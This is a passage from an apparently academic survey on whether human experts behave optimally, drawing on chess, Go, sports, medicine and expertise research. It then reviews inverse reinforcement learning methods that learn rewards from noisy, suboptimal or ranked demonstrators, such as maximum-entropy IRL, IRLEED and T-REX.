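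Some apparent mistakes may be good decisions, because a tablebase rates moves against perfect play and real opponents aren't perfect. Suppose a position is drawn, and a player can keep the draw or try a risky move that loses to one precise reply but wins against any other. If the opponent finds that reply only 30 percent of the time, the risky move earns 0.7 points on average and the safe one 0.5, yet the risky move is counted as a blunder. Some real mistakes aren't counted. If two moves both keep the draw but one sets the opponent a much harder problem, a player who chooses the other loses winning chances without blundering. The blunder rate can therefore be higher or lower than the rate of bad decisions against a human opponent.

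The amateurs were also playing fast. The researchers studied the effect of time in games that gave each side three minutes in total. The blunder rate hardly changed once a player had more than about ten seconds left, so running out of time explains only some of the blunders. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, probably because they stopped to think when they didn't know what to do.

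### Professional Go before and after superhuman programs

Go has no tablebase for ordinary play, but since 2016 it has had programs that beat every human. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one of them, KataGo, to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo gives its own move a 55 percent chance of winning and the professional's move 52 percent, the professional's move scores 97.

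The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and strong programs became available for study. The review *Computers and chess masters* cites another analysis of Go, by Choi and colleagues, in which the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points per move in less than two years and younger players improved more than older ones.

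Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement among the roughly 60 percent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99 percent of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21, which puts players in positions nobody could have prepared. The first move in a game that departs from all earlier games improved most, by about 1.1 points compared with 0.6 for other moves. These new moves had been about 0.6 points worse than the rest before 2016 and were nearly as good afterwards.

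It is hard to find a hidden goal that would make the earlier play optimal. Professionals play to win, and both players see everything on the board. Professionals also changed their play once they could study with the programs, and they would have had little reason to if the old moves had served their goals just as well. *Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

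These scores measure distance from KataGo, and nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play. A program can beat every human and still be far from optimal. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, the version that beat him 3–0 lost 89–11 a few months later to its successor, AlphaGo Zero.

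*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has exceeded 3,900 Elo points, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, the best human in history would win about one game in 1,600 against it. This figure is an extrapolation, because humans lose every game and the program's rating comes from playing other programs.

The professionals lacked some knowledge that no other person had either. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators. A learner that studied only human professionals' games from before 2016 would have had little reason to think such a move was good. It might have concluded that professionals avoided such moves because they disliked the results,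 when the professionals had never seriously considered them.

### Penalty kicks

In professional sport, researchers have to estimate the best choice from data, and when two opponents are trying to outguess each other they turn to game theory. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of lecture slides, give a simplified table of how often professional footballers score from penalties:

| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
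|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots right | 93% | 70% |

A kicker who always shot left would soon face goalkeepers who always went left, and would score 58 percent of the time. Both players need to be unpredictable. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. With these numbers, the kicker shoots left 38 percent of the time, the goalkeeper goes left 42 percent of the time, and the kicker scores about 80 percent of the time whichever way they shoot.

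This theory makes two testable predictions. A player's success rate should be the same for every option the player uses, and the order of choices should contain no pattern. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that 1,417 penalty kicks fit both predictions. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, add that the hypothesis of equal scoring rates was rejected for only 2 of the 22 kickers who had taken at least 30 penalties, and that about one rejection would be expected by chance. They also caution that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, so the test combines contests that may have different best strategies.

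Equal scoring rates are also weaker evidence about the kicker than they seem, because the goalkeeper's behaviour produces them. As long as the goalkeeper goes left 42 percent of the time, a kicker who always shoots left also scores 80 percent of the time. The kicker's own mix of left and right matters only because an opponent could exploit a different mix. Since both sides give the kicker the same chance of scoring, an observer can't infer from a kick to the left that this kicker prefers the left.

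### Tennis serves

Tennis provides better data because the same two players repeat the same contest for hours. Gauriot and colleagues analysed nearly 500,000 serves that a ball-tracking system had recorded in more than 3,000 professional matches. In men's matches, the server won the point about equally often whether the serve went left or right, as the theory predicts, and even with this much data the researchers could not reject the theory.

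The women's results fitted the theory less well than the men's. When Gauriot and colleagues divided the women's matches by the rank of the player receiving the serve, matches with a highly ranked receiver fitted the theory and the others clearly did not, so better players were closer to the theoretical optimum. One possible reason for the difference between the men's and women's games is that men serve faster and win 64 percent of points on their own serve, compared with 58 percent for women, so receiving badly may hurt a man's results more.

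The second prediction failed for both men and women, because the direction of one serve helped predict the direction of the next. Higher-ranked men showed less of this pattern than lower-ranked men.

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, the study cited earlier as an example of inferring beliefs from choices, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion about the best male players. They counted serves at the receiver's body as a third option and modelled the whole service game rather than single points. They also allowed success to depend on the score and on where the last two first serves had gone, because the server may find it easier to repeat a recent serve, and the receiver may find it easier to return one.

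For most of the elite players studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic, serves in some directions won significantly more often than serves in others. Nadal could have raised his probability of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent by always choosing the direction with the best estimated chance. Djokovic could have raised his against Nadal from 83 to 93.7 percent in the same way.

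Small errors produce these large gaps because tennis scoring amplifies a small advantage on each point. A server who wins 50 percent of points wins 50 percent of service games, but one who wins 55 percent of points wins 62.3 percent of games. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues calculated the gaps by assuming that the opponent keeps receiving as before. A real opponent would eventually notice a predictable serve, so they don't advise players to adopt these strategies. They also calculated less predictable strategies that would be harder to counter and still improved on what the players did.

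The two studies may disagree partly because success rates can be equal on average but unequal in particular situations. Suppose serves to the left win 70 percent of points at some scores and 60 percent at others, and serves to the right do the reverse. If a player serves both ways equally often at every score, each direction wins 65 percent overall, as the theory requires. But the player could win 70 percent of points by choosing the better direction at each score.

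Players might have a hidden goal, such as saving a good serve for an important point, but the model already covers the whole service game, so it would miss only serves saved for later games. Private information is harder to rule out, since the server might have a sore shoulder or notice where the receiver is standing. The researchers represent such things as random influences in their models but can't observe them directly. Their explanation is that players choose fairly sensibly given their beliefs but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses.

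### Football coaches, pitchers and golfers

Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, tested the same theory on more than 3 million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, and football teams passed too seldom. Both also switched between options more often than they would by chance, which made them easier to predict. Their rough estimate is that better choices could win a baseball team up to two more games a year and a football team more than half a game a season.

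Coaches in American football face a simpler choice on fourth down, the last of a team's four attempts to advance ten yards. The team can try again and risk handing over the ball where the play ends, or kick, either to score or to give the ball away further down the field. In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), the economist David Romer estimated the value of each option from records of play. Teams kicked about nine times out of ten when another attempt had the higher estimated value.

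Knowledge of their players that the records omit can't easily explain why coaches kick too often overall, because it should make them bolder on some occasions and more cautious on others. A hidden goal is a more plausible explanation. If owners and fans blame a coach more for a failed attempt than for a cautious kick, a coach who wants to keep the job may kick even when it lowers the team's chance of winning. The kick would then be optimal for the coach but not for the team, and a program trained on such decisions would learn the coach's reward function rather than the team's.

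Golfers don't have to outguess an opponent. Total strokes decide a tournament, so every putt is worth one stroke, whatever the player's score on that hole. Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, analysed more than 2.5 million putts by professionals. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a good player should need. The golfers were about two percentage points less likely to make a putt for one stroke under par than a comparable putt for par. They seemed to care more about avoiding a score over par than about getting one under par.

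Whether this is an error depends on the golfers' reward function. If they want only the lowest total score, they are losing strokes they could save, but if they also hate finishing a hole over par, the behaviour may suit them. An observer can't tell which is true from the putts alone, and one who assumed optimality would automatically choose the second explanation.

### Doctors deciding whom to test

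Doctors have far more private information than chess players. They can see how ill a patient looks, which may not be in the hospital's records. This makes it hard to show that a doctor who departs from a statistical prediction is wrong.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a program to predict emergency patients' risk of heart attack and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, and these patients gained little from it. They also left many high-risk patients untested. Many of these untested patients went on to have serious heart problems or die, which suggests that the doctors had not seen signs that they were safe.

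The fees hospitals earn for tests might explain the unnecessary ones, but they can't easily explain why the same doctors miss patients who need testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts with higher and lower testing rates, and the results supported both findings. They suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

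These results show that doctors make avoidable mistakes in a task they perform often. An observer who assumed that the doctors were optimal would have to suppose that they cared less about some high-risk patients than about some low-risk ones. The program is not an optimal doctor either, and the results don't mean that a novice would choose better.

### Which tasks produce reliable experts

Psychologists disagreed for decades about how good experts are, partly because they studied different people. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, observed that researchers on decision making had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers on thinking had mostly studied experts in stable subjects, such as physicists. Shanteau attributed the conflicting conclusions to these different tasks, and listed the characteristics that go with good and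 poor performance:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | experts disagree about it |
| problems are fairly predictable | problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
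| the task repeats itself | each task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| they can divide the problem into parts | they have to judge it as a whole |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts were among the experts who did well. Stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

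In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that people develop skilled intuitions only if their surroundings are regular enough to provide reliable cues, and if they have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two came from opposite sides of the dispute over expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, and Kahneman had spent years documenting errors of judgement.

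Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the cues they used, some of which had not yet appeared in medical publications. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. In one large study, experienced specialists predicted political events no better than people who simply read newspapers, so they were not experts at that task by the test of outperforming novices.

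Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease. His record would have looked excellent to an observer.

Both conditions apply to individual tasks, and most professions involve several. An auditor may be good at judging unpaid bills but bad at judging signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Experts can't always tell where their skill ends, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

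Experts' opinions of one another may not help much either. Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer questions. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but this ranking was a poor guide to how people performed. An engineer who picks demonstrators by reputation could therefore fail to find even the best available humans.

### Objections to the conditions

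In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus that experts become good decision makers only under conditions that researchers can specify. The details are less settled, partly because some of Shanteau's characteristics may be results of expertise as well as causes. For example, experts in a young field disagree and have few decision aids because nobody understands the field well yet. As knowledge improves, the same task can move from the right column of the table to the left.

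*The moderating effects of problem characteristics* argues that experts outperform novices most when a problem is moderately structured, and least at either extreme. This makes sense because nobody can do well on a problem with almost no structure, while on a highly structured one, such as a textbook physics problem, a careful novice may do as well as an expert. If so, experts may come closest to optimal on tasks where they have little advantage over novices.

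Campitelli and Gobet argue that the research tradition Kahneman helped to found treats human thinking as fixed and neglects how much experts improve their rules of thumb. The two conditions partly address this criticism because they make skill depend on what a person has had the chance to learn, but they do not specify how close a skilled person can get to the best possible choice.

Go makes it hard to treat good learning conditions as evidence that experts choose optimally. Its rules never change, every game ends in a clear result, and professionals study it for most of their lives. Yet they made little progress for 66 years and then improved within two years. Their earlier feedback was accurate, but it came from games against people with the same ideas, so the results showed which player was better without exposing the mistakes both players shared.

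Tennis players get faster feedback, but each point contains little information. Suppose serves to the left win 68 percent of points against a certain opponent and serves to the right win 65 percent. A player would need to hit about 3,900 serves in each direction against that opponent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Few pairs of players meet often enough. Practice can therefore leave small errors in place for a whole career, even though it corrects large ones because their effects are obvious.

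### Better than a novice and worse than a formula

Kahneman and Klein also explain why their colleagues could look at similar professionals and draw opposite conclusions. Klein's colleagues usually identify experts by comparing people with each other. For example, a fire captain is an expert if other firefighters say that a fire would have spread less under that captain's command. Kahneman's colleagues prefer to compare experts with a formula that makes the best use of the available information. A clinician can easily predict better than a novice but worse than a formula, and so count as an expert only by the first standard.

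A review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, found that statistical formulas predicted more accurately than experts in 63, about as accurately in 65 and less accurately in only 8. An expert who does worse than a formula with the same information can't be making the best use of that information. The formulas often made mistakes too, so they weren't necessarily optimal either.

Experts fall short of the best possible choice partly because they apply their own methods inconsistently, as one experiment on diagnosis shows. Twenty-nine clinicians used personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and tried it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because they gave each test score the clinician's usual weight in every case, while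 the clinicians' own weighting varied.

Nobody has a formula for a fire captain's best choice. Klein found that commanders usually think of one plan, imagine carrying it out, and use it if they see no problem. Their experience makes that first plan a good one, and they may be right not to look for another while a building is burning. But we can't tell from other firefighters' praise whether a better plan existed, because they learned from the same fires. Treating a captain as an optimal demonstrator requires separate evidence, either from a benchmark that doesn't depend on firefighters' beliefs or from a comparison of how different plans turned out. Without it, the captain's record supports only the claim that the captain fights fires better than most.

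## Near-optimal, noisy and ranked experts as weaker assumptions

If we know only that a captain fights fires better than most, a learner can still use the captain's records without assuming the captain is optimal. It can use a weaker assumption about how the captain's behaviour relates to the captain's goals. Researchers have tried four main ones, which require different knowledge about the demonstrators.

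| Assumption | What it claims | What the learner has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy optimality | Better actions are likelier, and mistakes are random slips | How reliable the demonstrator is, or how large the rewards are |
| Bounded suboptimality | The demonstrator loses no more than a stated amount | An upper limit on each demonstrator's suboptimality gap |
| Estimated expertise | Demonstrators share a goal, but each has their own bias and their own amount of noise | Who produced each demonstration |
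| Ranking | Some demonstrations are better than others | Which of two demonstrations is better |

### Noisy experts

In the Boltzmann model, the chance that someone picks the better of two options depends on β and on the difference d between the options' values:

P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

If someone picks the better of two options with probability p, and the options differ in value by d, then β is ln[p / (1 − p)] / d. When d is 1, an expert who is right 95 percent of the time has a β of ln 19, or about 2.94. A novice who is right 60 percent of the time has a β of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

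We can calculate these figures only because we know that d is 1. An observer who sees only the choices can estimate just the product βd. Someone with the novice's β of 0.41 would also be right 95 percent of the time if the better option were worth 7.3 more instead of 1. The same choices could therefore come from a reliable person who cares a little about the difference or an unreliable person who cares a lot.

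This ambiguity doesn't matter for a robot that only needs a policy, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It does matter if we want to compare how strongly two people feel about something. It also gets worse if reliability varies, as it does for experts who are good at only part of their job. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary between situations. With data from only one person, we then cannot separate the numbers that describe the reward from those that describe the mistakes. For example, we could not tell whether a doctor is careless with rashes or thinks they are unimportant.

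### Inferring a reward from noisy choices

Most current IRL methods that allow for noise descend from maximum-entropy IRL or Bayesian IRL.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, starts from features, the measurable properties of behaviour that the reward might depend on. The learner averages each feature over the demonstrations and looks for a policy with the same averages. Many policies usually match, so it chooses the most random one to avoid assuming that the demonstrator has preferences beyond those the averages require.

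Suppose a cyclist chooses among routes with no hills, one hill or two hills, and climbs half a hill per trip on average. Alternating between the flat route and the one-hill route would give this average, and so would taking the flat route three times in four and the two-hill route otherwise. The most random mix with this average is 61.6 percent flat, 26.8 percent one hill and 11.6 percent two hills. Each extra hill multiplies the probability of a route by 0.43, so this is the Boltzmann model with β set to 1 and a reward that falls by 0.83 per hill. For decisions that unfold over many steps, the method replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a soft maximum, V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), which gives some weight to every action.

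*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy that matches the demonstrators' average features earns only their average reward. A policy that copies the cyclist this way still climbs half a hill per trip on average. A designer could instead use the estimated penalty for hills to plan the best route, which is always the flat one. This improves on the cyclist if the hilly trips were mistakes, but not if the cyclist took them for the view and the designer left the view out of the features.

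Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps a probability for every candidate reward function instead of picking one. It starts from a prior P(R), which says how plausible each reward function is before anyone has watched the demonstrator, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) · P(R)

The Boltzmann model usually supplies the first factor on the right, and β determines how much each choice counts. In the toll-road example, a driver who values time at $20 an hour gains $1 by paying the toll, and a driver who values it at $12 loses $1. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between the two. With the expert's β of 2.94 per dollar, each payment multiplies the odds in favour of $20 by 19, so five payments bring them to about 2.5 million to one. With the novice's β of 0.41, each payment multiplies the odds by 1.5, and five bring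 them to less than 8 to 1. Labelling the driver an expert therefore makes the learner confident much sooner, even if the driver pays only because they have never heard of the free road.

### Noise as the cost of thinking

People often use the Boltzmann model because it is convenient, but there is also an argument for it. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ortega and Braun with showing that the model describes someone who chooses optimally once we count the cost of deliberation. The person starts with a probability p₀(a) of taking each action, and thinking changes it to p(a). Bigger changes cost more. The person maximises

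Σ p(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / p₀(a)]

The solution is p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)). If the person starts out indifferent between the actions, p₀ drops out and the Boltzmann model remains.

For the expert with a β of 2.94, being right 95 percent of the time brings a reward of 0.95, minus 0.17 for the effort of thinking, which leaves 0.78. Being right every time would raise the reward to 1 but the effort to 0.24, which leaves 0.76. The expert therefore does well to stop thinking at 95 percent, and is boundedly optimal if the formula describes the real effort of thinking.

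Real experts seldom start out indifferent, though, because practice gives them habits. Suppose that, before thinking, this expert has a 95 percent chance of choosing a familiar option, and the alternative is better by 1. The weights are then 0.95 × 1 for the familiar option and 0.05 × 19 for the better one. These are equal, so the expert chooses each half the time. A learner that ignores the habit will infer that the options are equally good. The justification therefore works best for people without relevant experience, although it is usually applied to experts.

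*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) defines the expert as an agent that maximises reward minus a penalty for thinking, and assumes that the learner knows the size of the penalty. If the learner has the wrong value, the paper's guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

Demonstrations from several environments also address the ambiguity that remains when the noise model is right. Demonstrations from one environment only partly determine the reward, but earlier studies found that observing the same expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify it. A robotics laboratory, for example, might change the weight or friction of the objects its operator handles. Villin and colleagues' method chooses the most informative environments,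 and it learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that the alternatives needed. Changing the environment works only if the expert is equally competent in the new ones, which is doubtful for skills that depend on recognising familiar patterns.

### Mistakes that are not noise

A learner that assumes all errors are random will mistake an expert's repeated error for a preference. Cundy and Filan studied one such error, which comes from planning in routines. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked before, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. If this person takes a taxi, the learner could wrongly infer that they enjoy riding in taxis.

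They simulated a taxi driver on a 5-by-5 grid who knows the way to certain places, such as a workplace next to a passenger's destination. The driver may go to the workplace first and then double back. Each move costs 1, except that up to five squares are free to enter, and the learner has to identify them from about 6.7 million possibilities. Given five trips, standard Bayesian IRL did badly, presumably because a detour looks like evidence of free squares. A version that allowed for the driver's routines remained accurate. It also did much better at predicting where people were heading in Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to another.

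The improved method kept its advantage when the learner had only a rough idea of which routines a person might use. But the learner has to consider every way of dividing a trip into routines, and the number of ways can grow exponentially. Cundy and Filan also had to guess what sort of mistake to look for. Their model suits London taxi drivers, who seem to plan by neighbourhood, but modelling a driver with false beliefs about the traffic would require a different one.

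### Limits on how much an expert loses

A learner can assume only a limit on how much reward the demonstrator's mistakes lose in total, without guessing what pattern they follow. For example, it might assume that the demonstrator scores at most 5 points less than an optimal policy would.

This approach keeps the feasible reward set, meaning every reward function that fits the demonstrations. If the demonstrator is optimal, the set contains all reward functions under which its policy is optimal. If the demonstrator is only known to be within ε of optimal, the set contains all reward functions under which the policy's suboptimality gap is at most ε. A small ε is a strong assumption and leaves few reward functions, while a large one may rule out none.

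In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) combine one optimal expert with several suboptimal ones, and the learner knows a limit on how suboptimal each of them is. Their example is a racing team that employs professionals, test drivers and young talents. The less skilled drivers are informative because they do things the professional never does, and the limit on their suboptimality restricts how bad those things can be.

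Suppose an expert driver who behaves optimally takes action A₁, a second driver takes A₂, and they behave identically afterwards. The reward for each action lies between 0 and 1. The expert's choice shows that A₁ is worth at least as much as A₂, which rules out half the possible pairs of rewards. If we also know that the second driver earns at most 0.1 less than the expert, the two rewards must be within 0.1 of each other, which rules out 81 percent of the remaining pairs. The second driver would add no information if they copied the expert exactly, or if the limit on their loss were so loose that any pair of rewards satisfied it.

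Poiani and colleagues show that learning from additional, suboptimal experts takes at least as much data as learning from a single expert, and possibly much more if the suboptimal experts rarely take some actions. Even with the extra information these experts provide, the learner can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by terms that cancel from one step to the next, because such terms don't change how much worse any action is than the best one.

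### Doing without an optimal expert

Requiring one optimal expert is a serious weakness if we doubt that any human qualifies. Kim and colleagues removed this requirement. Their learner takes a limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator can be, builds a feasible reward set for each, and keeps only the reward functions that belong to every set. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the result, and shrinks it exactly when the new demonstrator would be more suboptimal than their limit allows under some remaining reward function.

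Kim and colleagues measure success by how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the worst reward function still in the set. If this loss is zero, the policy is optimal under every reward function in the set. They prove two upper bounds on this loss.

One bound depends on having good demonstrators. Let d be the share of discounted time that a demonstrator spends on each combination of state and action, and d* the same for the optimal policy. The loss is at most

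min [ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε ]

where ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the differences between the shares, and the minimum covers all the demonstrators and all weighted averages of them. For example, someone who has to choose between two actions and picks the right one 95 percent of the time differs from the optimal policy by 0.05 on each action. If the limit is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.15.

The other bound does not require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. The loss is at most δ if, for every reward function under which the optimal policy would lose more than δ, some demonstrator lets the learner rule it out. This demonstrator must come within δ of their limit under some reward function for which that policy is in fact optimal. Changing from that reward function to the bad one must also raise the optimal policy's return by more than it raises the demonstrator's. The demonstrator then exceeds their limit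 under the bad reward function, so the learner discards it.

Even with a specialist for every part of a task, a learner may be unable to identify the true reward. Suppose the right choice is to go left at each of two junctions, and each wrong turn loses 1 point of reward. One driver goes left then right, the other goes right then left, and the learner knows that each loses exactly 1 point. Each driver would also lose 1 point if going right were correct at both junctions, so the learner can't tell the true reward from its opposite.

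Every such set also contains a constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good. To choose from the set, Kim and colleagues take the reward function under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline policy that the learner knows to be worse. In the junction example, knowing that going right twice is worse would be enough to recover the correct reward.

### When noisy and ranked methods stay wrong

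Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which the guarantee for their method is as tight as we like, yet maximum-entropy IRL or a ranking method remains wrong by a fixed amount. Suppose we add seven demonstrators who always pick the wrong action to the demonstrator who picks the right one 95 percent of the time, and a maximum-entropy learner gives the good demonstrator a β of 2.94 and each of the others 0.41. Its best estimate is that the wrong action is better, because the seven unreliable demonstrators together outweigh the reliable one. Under any reward function that satisfies the limits, however, the wrong action can be better by at most about 0.053, no matter how many bad demonstrators we add, because otherwise the good one would exceed their limit of 0.05.

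The method succeeds here because it is given correct information about which demonstrators are reliable. If someone mistakenly assigned the 0.05 limit to a bad demonstrator, the learner would discard the true reward.

In the ranking example, an optimal demonstrator and two mediocre ones all rank above a bad one. The ranking method gives all the reward to the action that the mediocre pair usually take. But the ranking has no comparisons between the optimal demonstrator and the mediocre pair, and adding those two would correct the result, so the example is better evidence against incomplete rankings than against rankings in general.

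Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the one before, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table gives the average loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, where 0 is best.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
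|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The specialists' result is more interesting because the learner nearly recovered the right reward even though each demonstrator knew only one of the 20 portals. A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the rest. The learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for maximum entropy and 50 percent for a score that treats all answers alike.

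In the grid test, every demonstrator had the same limit of 0.1 and every β was 1, so the maximum-entropy learner was given no information about which demonstrators were better. With human demonstrators, the harder problem is setting the limits, because a suboptimality gap depends on the true reward, which the learner is trying to find. The gap can be calculated exactly in chess endings only because we already know what the players want. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs. This is a practical way to tune a program, but the resulting limits don't measure anyone's expertise.

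### Estimating expertise from the demonstrations

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* presents a method, IRLEED, that tries to work out each person's expertise from the recordings. It gives demonstrator i two parameters. One is a bias εᵢ (unrelated to the limits above), which is the difference between the true reward and the reward the demonstrator acts on. The other is the familiar βᵢ, which sets how much their choices vary. The demonstrator's policy is then

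πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a))

where Qᵢ is the long-run value of an action under the biased reward r + εᵢ. A driver who always takes the same slow road has a large bias but little variance. One who picks roads carelessly may have no bias and a lot of variance.

IRLEED estimates the shared reward and each person's parameters together. It adjusts each person's bias to fit their own behaviour and the shared reward to fit everyone's, with more weight on people whose choices vary less. The fit has many solutions, since behaviour alone is not enough to separate goals from errors. In one, the shared reward is zero and each person's bias explains everything they do. The practical version discourages this by penalising large biases.

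The penalty amounts to assuming that what demonstrators have in common is their goal. If three cyclists behave as though their aversion to a hill is 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the learner will put the shared aversion near 0.8 and treat the differences as bias. If all three overestimate how bad hills are by the same amount, the learner cannot detect the error. Every Candidate Master in the Einstellung experiment preferred the same slower checkmate, and IRLEED would treat that preference as part of the goal.

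In a simulated grid world with five demonstrators at a time, IRLEED's policies did 30.3 percent better on average than those of maximum-entropy IRL across 121 combinations of bias and variance. The advantage was largest when demonstrators were strongly biased but consistent. In the game Lunar Lander, with biased and erratic demonstrations, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best of them, while the standard method it builds on scored 0.68 times as much. With clean demonstrations the two methods did about equally well.

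Experiments on two Atari games tested whether IRLEED could use recordings of skilled human players alongside those of a trained program. The human recordings came from screenshots, so their colours and timing were slightly off. Adding them raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q*bert, but hardly changed the standard method's scores.

In a test with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the researchers mixed one expert demonstration with one mediocre and one very poor one. IRLEED did better than the standard method on this mixture, but both did worse than when they learned from the expert alone, so knowing who the expert is remains more useful than having to estimate it. The researchers give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL, and outside the grid world they tested only how well the resulting policies performed.

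### Ranked demonstrations

If an expert is someone who reliably outperforms novices, recordings of both provide a rough ranking. Ranking is the assumption that best matches this definition of expertise, because a method that learns from rankings doesn't need a measure of how close anyone comes to optimal.

T-REX, a method from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learns from such rankings. It trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state so that better demonstrations get higher totals. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the predicted totals for two demonstrations, the model gives the probability that j is better as

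exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

and training raises this probability for pairs in which j really ranks higher. The program then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the learned reward.

Suppose a robot's three best attempts at running cover 1, 2 and 3 metres. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes these attempts nearly optimal. T-REX looks for a reward that reproduces their ranking, such as one point for every metre. A robot that maximises this reward may run much further than 3 metres. Ranking even one attempt strictly above another also rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour in ordinary IRL.

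Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from partly trained programs and ranked the demonstrations by true score.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero. In Q*bert, its score came from a repeatable trick that none of the demonstrations contained, although the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. When trained on recordings of human novices, T-REX clearly beat the best player in three of five games.

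### What a ranking has to reveal

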